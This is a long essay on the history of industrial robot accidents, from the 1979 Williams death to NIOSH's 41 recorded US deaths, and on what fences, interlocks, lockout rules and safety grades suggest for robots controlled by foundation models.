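# What Industrial Robot Accidents Suggest About Robots Controlled by Foundation Models

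## Robot cells, safeguards and robots controlled by foundation models

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a workplace. Factories use these robots to weld, paint, load other machines and stack boxes, and most repeat movements that a person programmed in advance. Engineers have recently begun to let foundation models, large general-purpose AI models of the kind behind chatbots, choose what a robot does. Accidents with programmed arms go back decades. CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports that NIOSH, the federal research institute for occupational safety, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Robots controlled by foundation models have no comparable record yet. What can accidents with programmed arms teach us about robots whose actions a general model chooses?

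Much of what industrial robot accidents suggest about robots controlled by foundation models depends on the fence, the gate, the switches and the wiring behind them, none of which involve AI.

### An ordinary cell

A robot cell is the enclosed area in which a robot works. *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, a case study from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes typical cells. Rotating tables carry car suspension parts from station to station, and robots grease the parts inside fenced cages. Each arm has a tool at its wrist. A controller (a computer with power electronics and connections to sensors) stores the task program and drives the motors. OSHA's manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, warns that a program that looks monotonous may include movements so rare that people do not expect them.

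The fence keeps people from reaching the danger point, so its dimensions are based on how far a person can reach. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, says that if the robot arm could crush someone at a height of 1.4 metres, a 1.4-metre fence must stand 1.1 metres back from the danger point, while a two-metre fence needs no extra distance. The gap at the bottom may not exceed 18 centimetres.

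People enter through a gate with an interlock, a device that stops the machine when the gate opens and keeps it from starting until the gate closes. Designers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so if an arm takes half a second to stop, the person can walk 0.8 metres in that time. If someone could reach the arm before it stops, the gate also needs a lock that keeps it shut until the danger has passed.

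Openings where parts go in and out often have a light curtain instead of a gate. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the arm when a hand or body breaks one of them. It has to stand some distance from the arm, because the arm travels a little further after the stop signal. The curtain can't detect someone who has already walked all the way through it, so cells have a reset button, which a worker presses to confirm that the area behind the curtain is empty.

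Every operating position has a red emergency-stop button on a yellow background. Releasing the button must not restart the arm; restarting it requires a separate start command.

A programmer uses the teach pendant, a handheld control, to move the arm through its task, often while standing inside the fence. In this mode the usual speed limit is 250 millimetres per second. The pendant also has an enabling switch with three positions, and the arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch halfway in. The arm stops if the programmer lets go or clenches, since a frightened person may do either. However, the separate key that commands the movement need not meet the same reliability requirements, and if that key is faulty, squeezing the enabling switch alone can set the arm moving. DGUV wants employers to mention this in training.

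Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the 2025 edition of the international robot safety standard requires a cell to protect people from the risk but does not require a fence. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may provide the protection instead.

### Moving, waiting, stopped, locked out

A robot that stands still may be in any of three conditions, and they look much alike from the gate.

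| State | Power to the motors | What makes the arm move next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving | On | The program is already running |
| Waiting for a signal | On | A sensor or a neighbouring machine, without warning |
| Protective stop | Off or on, depending on the type of stop | A reset and restart, or in some cells an automatic restart once the area is clear |
| Locked out | Off at the source, switch locked, stored energy released | Someone removes the lock and restores power |

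Waiting is especially dangerous because the robot looks stopped but can move as soon as a part arrives or a clamp closes. DGUV lists waiting positions and unexpected start-up among the hazards that set robots apart from other machines, and a Michigan Tech training page tells students not to assume that a robot has finished its task because it has stopped moving. In one accident in OSHA's manual, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light sensor clean while the cell was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal to resume, and the robot started moving and struck the worker. Nothing in OSHA's description points to a broken part or a faulty program.

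A protective stop occurs when a safeguard halts the arm. The OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industrial equipment, repeats the official definition, in which motion ceases but the program logic is kept so that work can restart easily. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts motor power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the arm has halted, and the safety system monitors the standstill. Category 2 causes less wear on the hardware and saves time. Where sensors can establish that nobody is left inside the cell, the arm may resume without anyone pressing a button.

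Lockout removes a machine's energy instead of commanding the machine to hold still. At the greasing cell, a worker went in through the interlocked gate to free a jammed arm and, following the employer's practice, locked nothing out. As the arm came free, the worker tripped an electric eye. The arm cycled, struck the worker's own arm and injected it with grease. The employer maintained that no movement was possible once the gate was open, and that restarting would have required someone to close it and press several buttons. OSHA replied that a gate switch is only control circuitry and leaves the machine's energy in place (a federal appeals court disagreed with the agency about whether the lockout rule covered this job). OSHA does not explain how the arm cycled with the gate open. Perhaps the most useful lesson is that a worker behind an open gate depends on a chain of signals that the worker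 cannot inspect.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

Engineers call each such link a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would immediately increase the risk to someone. An example is stopping the arm when the gate opens. This needs a sensor on the gate, logic that processes the signal, and something that acts on the motors, and it fails if any of them fails. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) therefore add up the failure probabilities of these parts. If opening a gate has to stop five drives, all five enter the sum, and the total may be too high. In that case, they advise counting only the drives that could hurt a person standing at that gate.

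The total determines the performance level, a grade from a to e. The last column below converts the hourly figures into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
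| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A failure is "dangerous" here if the function would not work when someone needed it, whether or not anybody gets hurt. Doosan Robotics' manual section *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives a rate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the protective stop. That rate falls within level d and amounts to about one failure in 290 years of continuous operation. A thousand such arms running around the clock would have three or four of these failures a year.

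To find the level a machine needs, the designer asks how badly it could injure someone, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A paper-cutting guillotine, where an operator reaches under a fast blade all day, needs level e. For robots, the 2011 standard required level d in nearly all cases. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, these include d for the protective stop, the enabling switch and the reduced speed, but only c for the emergency stop. The lower level for the emergency stop makes more sense if one treats it, as Hauke and colleagues do, as a backup for when the guards have failed or someone has bypassed them.

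These grades describe how often the equipment fails and don't account for workers bypassing it, which matters when reading accident reports. A gate switch with an excellent rating doesn't protect a worker who has taped a spare actuator to it.

### Two systems in one robot

The safety functions run in a separate system, which has to supervise the program that carries out the production task because, according to DGUV, that program normally does not meet the safety requirements. In most cases the safety system has two channels that compare results, so that one fault cannot disable both. It monitors a few simple quantities, such as the arm's speed and position, the state of the gate and, in some robots, the force of a contact. It can stop the arm without any information about the arm's task.

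In principle, an engineer can replace the task program with a learned model without changing the supervising system, and the arm will still stop when the gate opens.

But people outside the fence still need protection from an arm that swings the wrong way and hits the fence. DGUV's guidance calls for extra measures, such as mechanical stops or a monitored limit on the arm's range, at places where people spend a lot of time. German car makers and their suppliers set the threshold at one to two hours a day. Beside a traffic route or a storage area, the guidance relies on the user program to keep the arm away from the fence. That is reasonable with a fixed program, because no line of code sends the arm there and someone has watched the program run. A model that works out its movements afresh does not give that assurance, so an integrator who replaces a fixed program with such a model removes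 a safeguard that nobody had listed as one.

Monitoring speed and position does not reveal every hazard. An arm can stay within its permitted space and speed and still tip a container of solvent over someone's hands. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, points out that an instruction with no harmful words may still lead to a hazardous action, and that text filters do not test whether a movement is physically safe. The survey calls for checks on the proposed action as well as hardware that can block it.

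### What the model controls

An embodied foundation model is a large general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that chooses a robot's actions. The most direct form is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movement commands. "Agent" is a looser term that usually means a model that pursues a goal over many steps, checking the result of each before choosing the next. Feng and colleagues place all of these in a robot's decision layer, above the drivers and communication software, which sit above the motors and sensors.

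Suppose a worker tells a robot to put the dented cartons in the red bin. No one has programmed the positions of the cartons or defined a dent.

A vision-language-action model would process images of the scene and output a stream of small movements, correcting them as new images arrive, until the cartons are in the bin. Low-level electronics would still turn each command into motor current, but an engineer would have no finished program to read beforehand. In another design, the model only identifies the dented cartons and writes a plan or a few lines of code, such as "pick carton three, place in red bin". A conventional controller then computes the path with routines that engineers have already tested. Someone can check the plan before anything moves, and the controller can reject a target that is out of reach. The model may still choose the wrong carton, or send the arm to a bin while a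 worker is leaning over it.

The accident record applies more closely to a robot that carries out a model's plans with conventional routines than to one whose joints the model controls directly, because the first robot's arm moves much like those of the machines in the record. The biggest change is in predictability. OSHA describes an ordinary robot's movements as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, but engineers are drawn to foundation models precisely because these vary. The setting may also change. The international standard for robot cells (ISO, 2025) covers only workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a shop or a home, whatever controls it.

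### A cause is not a rate

The accident record can support the inference that a cause of past accidents will persist when a foundation model replaces a robot's task program. Workers go into cells because a jam has stopped production, the arm they approach still has power, and a stray signal can start it moving. Replacing the program does not by itself change any of these conditions. A single well-described accident can support this inference, because it depends on whether each condition still holds. The inference can fail if one of them no longer does. For example, a robot that reliably clears its own jams removes the workers' reason to go in.

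The other inference is that past accident rates will persist, for example as the same number of injuries per thousand robot-years (a robot-year is one robot in service for one year). This is a much stronger claim because a rate depends on how often people come near the robot, how fast and heavy it is, and what safeguards separate them from it. A new kind of robot may change all of these at once, in either direction.

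Hauke and colleagues allow machine designers to count a low accident history in a new machine's favour, lowering the required performance level by one step, but only if the machines being compared have identical risks, identical safeguards and the same operating and safety concept. A model-controlled arm at an open workbench does not meet that condition when compared with a fenced welding robot. Even when a machine does meet it, its required level may not drop below that of the older machines, because a good record behind strong safeguards is no evidence of what would happen behind weaker ones.

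## The first deaths and the rules for entering a robot's cell, 1979 to 1992

There were too few early robot deaths to calculate a rate, but courts and investigators described some in enough detail to show what the worker was doing and why the robot moved. The best known are the deaths of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981, and a die-cast operator, unnamed in the official reports, in Michigan in 1984.

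### Three deaths

At Williams's plant, an automated storage system from Litton Systems kept castings on high shelves, and one-ton transfer vehicles with mechanical arms fetched them. In late January 1979 the system was malfunctioning, and Williams, who was 25, climbed to its third level. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the machine kept working and that nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

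Accounts differ about why he went in. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), said he was investigating the malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part by hand because the machine was too slow. Either way, he went in because the machine was working badly, and its vehicles still had power.

The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered Litton to pay them $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton alleged that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lockout system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) on a point of law about who may pass on the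 cost of a settlement, so the courts never established whether Ford had broken such an agreement. If Litton's allegation was correct, the plant had a way to make the area safe and was not using it that day.

Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Akashi, went to check a malfunctioning robot on 4 July 1981. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts that Urada hopped over the fence and then activated the arm by accident. It crushed him against a neighbouring machine. His colleagues did not know how to work the controls, or that opening the fence would have stopped the robot, and could do nothing until someone switched it off.

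Posch's account is a late retelling. *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, a doctoral thesis (Jones, 1986), reproduces a Japanese labour ministry survey that may contain an earlier one. The ministry's table lists the death of an unnamed worker in 1981, probably Urada. In this version, the worker had been adjusting a machine tool beside the robot. Someone pushed the start button, and the robot's arm extended from behind and caught the worker against the tool. The two accounts disagree about which machine needed attention, but in both, the arm received a start command while a person stood between it and something solid.

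The 1984 death is much better documented, because NIOSH sent an epidemiologist and two engineers to the plant a month later. The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of which it had automated. At one of these, a second-hand hydraulic robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank to cool it and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails, the upper one at waist height, ran along two sides of the robot's space and included an interlocked gate. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the rails left openings of 32 inches (81 centimetres) between the gate and the casting machine and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the other end, beside the press.

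At about one o'clock on Saturday 21 July, the operator entered the robot's cell while the robot was running, either by climbing over or through the rails or by using a gap. He was carrying an air hose, and several co-workers thought he meant to blow scrap metal off the floor, though nobody knows for certain. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) reports that another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold. The operator had 15 years' experience in die casting. Three weeks earlier he had finished the manufacturer's one-week course, which warned against entering while the robot was running. Colleagues who had seen him do so before had also warned him.

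The back of the robot swung round and pinned the operator against a steel pole four inches thick. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still driving it along its path. The worker at the next machine could not see the spot and heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Co-workers tried to move the robot off him with its teach pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing eventually moved it with a pendant from another robot. The operator died five days later of brain damage that followed cardiac arrest.

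The medical examiner found no crush injury, and X-rays showed no damage to the man's bones or organs. The force was probably modest for industrial machinery and killed him because it was sustained. If the arm had hit him just as hard and then backed away, he might only have been bruised.

### The rail and the pole

Investigators concluded that the rail was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry. A waist-high rail does little to stop someone who has decided to go in, and the 32-inch opening was about as wide as an ordinary door. The interlock worked only when people entered through the gate.

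The plant had installed the pole to stop the arm from swinging too far if the robot went out of control. But the rear of this type of robot swings round when the robot turns, and it passed close enough to the pole to trap a person. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that neither the operator nor the management had recognised this pinch point. People around a robot tend to watch the arm, so the operator may well have thought he was in the safe part of the cell.

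Sanderson and colleagues connect the pole to the company having acquired its robot second-hand. Someone who fits a used robot into an existing line has to improvise safeguards around the equipment already there, and a small firm may have nobody who has done it before. They recommend that plants stop using such poles and paint the robot's full range of motion on the floor.

NIOSH nevertheless wrote that the major factor may have been the victim's behaviour. This seems to me-less a finding than a choice of emphasis.

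The company responded by replacing the rails with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps. NIOSH wrote that the new fence made unauthorised entry impossible, while Sanderson and colleagues wrote only that it made entry more difficult. The second claim is easier to defend, since Urada had climbed over a fence three years earlier.

CDC called this the first documented robot-related death in the United States, although a jury had already decided the Williams case by then. NIOSH was only just setting up a programme to record robot accidents, so researchers looking for such deaths could miss even one that had gone to trial. The Japanese ministry's table includes a death from 1978, so Williams may not have been the first person killed by a robot either, though many accounts say he was.

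### How clearing a fault restarts the machine

Sanderson and colleagues compared the 1984 death with four in Japan. In all five cases, a trained and experienced worker entered the cell to fix an apparent fault and got past a safety measure, deliberately or not. The robot then hit the worker from behind and pushed them against another piece of equipment. The researchers acknowledge that five cases are limited evidence, but being hit from behind makes sense if a worker is looking at the faulty part and the arm is elsewhere.

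The three deaths had different triggers. The die-cast robot was in its normal cycle, and Urada apparently started the arm himself. The 1978 death shows more clearly how a stationary robot can start without anyone intending it. A worker using both hands to take a badly finished part off a conveyor tripped a limit switch, which detects when something has reached a certain position. The robot that loaded and unloaded the parts then moved and killed the worker from behind.

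Suppose a robot unloads a press, and its program makes it wait until a sensor detects a finished part. A part jams just short of the sensor. The arm stops with its motors powered and stays still until the signal comes. Production has halted, so someone goes in and frees the part, which slides forward onto the sensor. This sends the controller the missing signal, and the arm carries out its next step at full speed where the worker is leaning. Apart from the original jam, everything has worked as designed.

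A worker cannot easily tell this kind of halt from a safer one. Jones summarises an analysis by the Japanese researchers Sugimoto and Kawaguchi of seven kinds of halt, including an emergency stop, a pause, a halt after the controller detects a fault, a wait for another machine, the end of a program, and an apparent halt in which the arm is actively holding a position. Some of these cut all power, some cut only the hydraulic pump or the supply to the position controls, and a pause may cut nothing. The effect of each kind of halt also varies between robot designs, so experience with one make can mislead a worker about another.

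Replacing the limit switch with a camera and a foundation model would not remove this hazard. If the model resumes work when the images show a clear conveyor, clearing the conveyor will still start the robot.

### What the early surveys counted

A few deaths cannot show how common this kind of accident was. Several researchers in the 1970s and 1980s collected larger samples, most of which Jones reviews. *A Risk Assessment of Human-Robot Interface Operations* (Alvarado, 2002) summarises a later American analysis by Jiang and Gainer, who gathered accident reports from the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Japan.

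| Survey | Accidents | Who was hurt, or during what work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sugimoto, Japan, published 1977 | 18 | 12 in programming, manual control, installation, adjustment or repair; 2 in normal operation; 2 after unauthorised entry; 2 other |
| Carlsson, Sweden, 1979–83 | 36 | 15 in repair, programming and similar work; 14 in adjustments during operation; 7 other |
| Labour ministry, Japan, 1978–82 | 11, including 2 deaths | 8 "during operation"; 1 each in adjustment, inspection and teaching |
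| Jiang and Gainer, four countries, published 1987 | 32 | 72% operators, 19% maintenance workers, 9% programmers |

The surveys appear to disagree about whether robots hurt people mainly during repair and programming or during ordinary production, in large part because they label accidents differently. Sanderson and colleagues put 14 of Carlsson's 36 accidents under normal operation. The table that Jones reproduces lists the same 14 as adjustments in the course of operation, and Carlsson describes the typical case as a person adjusting material by hand close to an unguarded arm. If these 14 are counted as interventions (non-routine entries to the machine), the share of accidents that happened during interventions rises from 42% to 81%.

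The ministry's figures change even more. It filed eight of its 11 accidents under operation, but its descriptions show that in seven of those eight someone was removing a bad part, retrieving a dropped or needed one, cleaning, repairing or servicing. In 1982, two years before the die-cast operator went in with an air hose, a worker was blowing scrap off a lathe with an air gun when the robot's arm caught the worker's hand. Ten of the 11 descriptions clearly involve an intervention. In the other, a welding robot malfunctioned, the worker came within its reach, and the arm flung the worker against a machine.

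Jiang and Gainer's sample is harder to use because the summary gives the victims' jobs but not what they were doing. The large share of operators does not show that normal production was dangerous, since operators are usually the people who clear jams. A French survey of 54 accidents between 1983 and 1988, also in Alvarado's review, found that line operators and maintenance staff each made up 46% of the victims. In a German survey, 87% of the victims were programming, repairing or maintaining the robot.

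These percentages cover only recorded accidents. They do not show how dangerous an hour of repair was compared with an hour of production, because nobody counted the hours. Repair and programming probably took far less time than production, in which case they were more dangerous per hour than the percentages suggest.

The accident rates are even weaker evidence. Carlsson's first survey, which covered 21 branches of the Swedish metalworkers' union, found 15 accidents in two and a half years and produced an estimate of 2.5 accidents a year for every 100 robots. A later Swedish study estimated one per 100, using data it reported as incomplete. In Japan, the ministry found 11 accidents in four and a half years at 190 plants, which had about 4,340 robots by the end of the period. If all those robots had been there from the start, the rate would be about 0.06 per 100 robot-years. The true rate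 must be higher, because the number of robots was growing, but the gap between the Swedish and Japanese rates is still too wide for safer Japanese factories to explain.

Part of the gap may come from what counted as a robot. Sugimoto put the number of robots in Japan at about 150,000, while the British Robot Association accepted 65,000. Many accidents also went unrecorded or were counted under other machines, as *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, by Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues, notes. One American car maker reported only 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years, while Sweden was recording seven or eight a year serious enough to put someone on sick leave.

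Researchers also disagreed about how often to blame the worker. Jiang and Gainer found a specific cause in 24 of their 32 cases, and named human error as the primary cause in 13 of those 24. Sugimoto attributed 18% of 350 incidents from a Japanese research institute to operator error and the rest to mechanical or electrical problems. In 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO) attributed most mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, but the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) puts the share below 20% in the investigations it discusses and concludes that careful behaviour cannot prevent accidents caused by system faults.

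The 1984 death shows why such figures vary so much. One analyst could code it as human error, because the operator ignored his training, and another as poor safeguarding, because the rail had a gap as wide as a door. Jiang and Gainer listed human error most often, but named missing or inadequate safeguards as the major cause of accidents. The surveys' descriptions agree fairly well on what the person was doing when the robot struck, which is easier to establish than who was at fault.

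### The first robot rules

Japan acted first. *Labor Law*, a review of Japanese legislation from 1983 by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, describes an ordinance that took effect that July. Employers had to have railings, fences or similar precautions in place while a robot was running. Before anyone taught a robot within its reach, the employer had to set rules for the speed of work, for signals between workers and for restarting. The people teaching it, or their supervisor, had to be able to stop the robot, and nobody else could be allowed to operate it. For inspection and repair, the employer normally had to stop the robot, lock its operating switch and post a notice, but could leave it running by taking nearly the same precautions as for teaching.

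The reviewers thought the ordinance came late. They wanted it to require employers to interrupt normal operation for teaching and examination, except during a trial run. The exception for inspection with the power on was a practical concession that American regulators would later have to consider too.

In the United States, NIOSH issued the alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) five months after the die-cast operator's death. It recommends barriers with interlocked gates, and light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors behind them to detect anyone who gets in another way. It also recommends putting barriers around posts and giving workers instruments to diagnose faults from outside. If a worker must be within the robot's reach, a second person should stand ready to turn it off. Urada's colleagues were present but could not help him, so the second person also has to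 know how the controls work.

Under one of the alert's recommendations, supervisors may let someone enter once the robot is powered down, running at reduced speed or on "hold". This looks too weak given the mechanism described above, because a robot on hold may still have its motors powered.

The first American robot safety standard, R15.06, followed in 1986 as a voluntary industry standard from the Robotic Industries Association. Under the 1984 draft, safeguards should match the type and level of hazard. Sanderson and colleagues explain that chains, ropes, railings and lines on the floor only warn people, and that a more hazardous robot may need a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate. They also report that some European companies were cutting back on guards at the time, in the hope that workers who felt less protected would be more careful. Sanderson and colleagues give no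 evidence that this reduced injuries.

OSHA's 1987 *Guidelines for Robotics Safety*, like the industry standard, advised employers but did not have the force of a regulation. OSHA drew on the Swedish and Japanese surveys, and in its later manual for inspectors it accordingly calls for safeguards that protect engineers, programmers and maintenance staff as well as operators. A fence alone does not protect these workers when their jobs require them to be inside it.

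### A lockout, step by step

The binding American rule, OSHA's regulation 29 CFR 1910.147 on the control of hazardous energy, came in September 1989. It covers the servicing and maintenance of machines, not only robots, whose unexpected start-up or stored energy could injure someone. A lockout at a robot cell under this rule goes roughly as follows.

1. A trained worker identifies every source of energy. A robot may have an electrical supply, compressed air for its gripper and hydraulic pressure, and a raised arm can fall under its own weight.
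2. The worker tells the people nearby and shuts the robot down with its normal controls.
3. The worker opens the main electrical switch and closes the air and hydraulic valves, so that no energy can reach the machine.
4. Everyone who will work on the robot puts a personal lock on the switch and valves and keeps the key.
5. The worker releases whatever energy remains, for example by bleeding the pressure from the lines and propping up the arm.
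6. The worker checks that the lockout has succeeded, usually by trying to start the robot, and returns the control to "off".

After the job, the workers remove their tools, replace the guards, check that nobody is inside and take off their own locks before anyone restores the power.

Each of these steps addresses a kind of accident that had already happened or soon would. In one of the four Japanese deaths, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still inside. Personal locks prevent this because the robot cannot start until the colleague has come out and removed the lock. Releasing stored energy matters even when the power is off. Alvarado describes a maintenance worker who died in 1997 while changing a hose on a robot that was switched off. He had not released the hydraulic pressure, and the robot hit his head.

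Lockout also prevents this kind of restart. A worker who frees a part from a locked-out cell may still push it onto the sensor, but the robot has no power, so the signal can't start it. The worker doesn't need to know which of the seven kinds of halt the robot was in, or what its controller would have done next. Lockout therefore works the same way for a robot controlled by a foundation model, provided that people lock it out.

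### The exception for minor servicing

The rule does not cover normal production. It applies to servicing during production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard, or put any part of the body into the danger zone. Even then, minor tool changes, adjustments and other small jobs are exempt if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer protects the worker effectively in some other way.

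Replacing a worn welding tip several times a shift might qualify, if opening the gate cuts the motor power and only the person inside can allow a restart. Searching for an intermittent fault would not, because it is neither routine nor repetitive. Jams are harder to classify. An employer has a better argument that clearing jams is routine if the cell jams twenty times a shift than if it jams once a month, even though workers then enter the cell far more often. OSHA and a federal appeals court could disagree about whether the rule covered the jammed arm at the greasing cell partly because the answer depends so much on how one describes the job.

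The exception exists because a full lockout can take much longer than a ten-second adjustment, and stopping a whole line for every small job would be expensive. But the surveys suggest that many people were hurt during small jobs. The Japanese ministry's cases include a worker picking up a fallen part and another cleaning a piece of equipment. The exception is safe only if the alternative protection is good, which is harder for the people relying on it to check than a lockout, where they can simply try the start button.

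### Work that needs the power on

Some work, such as teaching the robot, can't be done with the robot locked out because the arm has to move. Sugimoto and Kawaguchi also note that someone checking a complicated path, such as an arc weld, has to be very close to the end of the moving arm to judge whether the path is accurate. The work is slow and tiring, and the person's attention wanders.

Finding a fault often requires power too. A cable may lose contact only when the wrist bends past a certain angle, or a joint may drift only once its motor has warmed up, and neither fault shows up with the power off. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, from the Association for Advancing Automation, quotes a practitioner who estimates that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need power at some point and compares the job to diagnosing an engine, which has to be running. This is one person's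 estimate, but few maintenance workers would find it surprising.

The lockout rule makes some allowance for this. Workers may remove the locks to test or position a machine once they have cleared away their tools and moved everyone out of danger. They must then cut the power and lock it off again before continuing the service work. This is enough when a technician can watch the test from outside the fence, but not when the technician has to watch a cable move inside the wrist from 30 centimetres away. Protecting someone that close depends on controlling how the live robot moves.

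The main safety measure is a limit on the robot's speed. The 1984 draft of the American standard required every robot capable of hazardous motion to have a slow speed, and the limit for teaching became 250 millimetres per second, which is now usual. Sanderson and colleagues complained that nobody had determined a safe slow speed by experiment, though Sugimoto had tried in 1984. In that experiment, which Alvarado summarises, people pressed a button that was supposed to raise a robot's arm, but the arm came towards them instead. Sugimoto measured how far it travelled before they stopped it by releasing the button.

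The distance grew in proportion to the speed. Programmers and maintenance workers normally come within 20 to 30 centimetres of the arm, so Sugimoto looked for a speed at which the arm would travel less than 20 centimetres, and recommended 140 millimetres per second. By the same proportion, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second could travel up to 36 centimetres, which is more space than those workers usually have. A programmer late in a shift may also react more slowly than the participants, who were expecting to press and release a button. The limit of 250 millimetres per second gives people more time to get away, but on these figures it does not guarantee that they will.

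The three-position enabling switch, which stops the arm if the programmer either lets go or clenches, is meant to shorten reaction time. The 1999 edition of the American standard required it on new pendants. The switch protects the person holding it, but a second technician inside the cell has to rely on that person to release or clench it, unless the second technician also has one.

Neither measure limits how hard the arm presses, and a slow arm can pin a person against a pole just as a fast one can. The die-cast operator died without a crush injury, pinned by a robot that had already stalled. Cutting the power might not have freed him, because his rescuers had to drive the robot away from his body. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses the arm when it meets an unexpected obstruction, and reported that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system.

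Foundation models could make this kind of work more common. A robot controlled by one may have no fixed program to read, so a technician who wants to know why it drops a part may have to watch it try again, perhaps many times and from close by. Cameras and recorded data could let technicians do some of that work from outside the fence, which is what NIOSH wanted from remote diagnostics in 1984.

By 1992 the American standard had been revised once, and the International Organization for Standardization had published its own robot safety standard. Even with these rules, workers had to enter robots' cells. When Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan, almost thirty years after the ordinance, the most common cause was still people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection.

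## What death and injury records show, 1992 to 2026

Most of the early surveys covered a few dozen accidents or fewer. Since 1992 the United States has had a much fuller record of deaths, the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles it from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files, and usually requires at least two documents to confirm that a death was work-related.

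The census has no code for robots, so Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the written descriptions of deaths from 1992 to 2017 for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part. Layne counted a worker who fell from a height while maintaining a robot and another whom a robot arm knocked into a different machine, but excluded deaths where the description mentioned robots only as part of the worker's regular job.

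### Forty-one deaths

This left 41 deaths in 26 years, or about three every two years. Machines of all kinds killed about 770 American workers a year over much of the same period, according to LexisNexis (2015), so robots accounted for roughly one machine death in 500.

In 34 of the 41 cases (83%) the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 (78%) it struck or trapped the person while moving under its own power. Twelve of the deaths happened in plants that make vehicles and other transport equipment. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each. At least 29 of the victims worked for employers with more than 100 staff, probably because few smaller firms could afford robots at the time.

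The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of them specify the kind, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People do these jobs to get a stopped or malfunctioning machine running again, often in a hurry. They are also the jobs for which a full lockout seems most excessive.

Much of this is missing from the official injury codes. Only 11 of the 41 deaths are coded as involving running machinery "during maintenance, cleaning", and another 14 as involving running machinery in general. Layne found the larger number by reading the descriptions.

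### Did maintenance become more dangerous?

Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 (42%) and 16 of the 22 from 2005 onwards (73%). With so few deaths, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 16 even if nothing had changed (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts).

The descriptions also became more detailed. At first 10 of 19 named the type of robot, and later 20 of 22 did. That number and the number mentioning maintenance both doubled while deaths hardly changed, as one would expect if maintenance had always been equally common and officials had begun to mention it more often.

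The timing fits this explanation less well, because BLS didn't greatly expand the space for descriptions until 2011, when nearly half of the later period had passed. Layne suggests that the records also improved as officials gained experience and safety specialists took more interest in robots. A better test would compare only the descriptions that name the robot, but Layne doesn't break the deaths down this way.

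The rise is therefore weak evidence that maintenance became a bigger part of the problem. The overall share of 59% is more useful. Someone writing a short description can easily leave out that the worker was doing maintenance but is unlikely to invent it, so Layne treats the figure as a minimum.

### From 61 deaths to 41

NIOSH had earlier used the same census to identify 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to ISHN's *Man v. machine* (2017). CDC now gives Layne's figure of 41 for a longer period, so at least 20 of the earlier deaths must no longer be counted. Neither ISHN nor Layne explains why.

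The most likely reason is that the earlier count included deaths whose descriptions mentioned a robot that was not involved. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* shows how easily this can happen. Under the keyword "Robot", it lists investigations of nine deaths between January 2019 and February 2024, one of them from natural causes. Only three of the titles mention a robot. Others describe a worker lubricating machine rollers and one struck by a concrete board, though a robot may have been involved in those deaths too.

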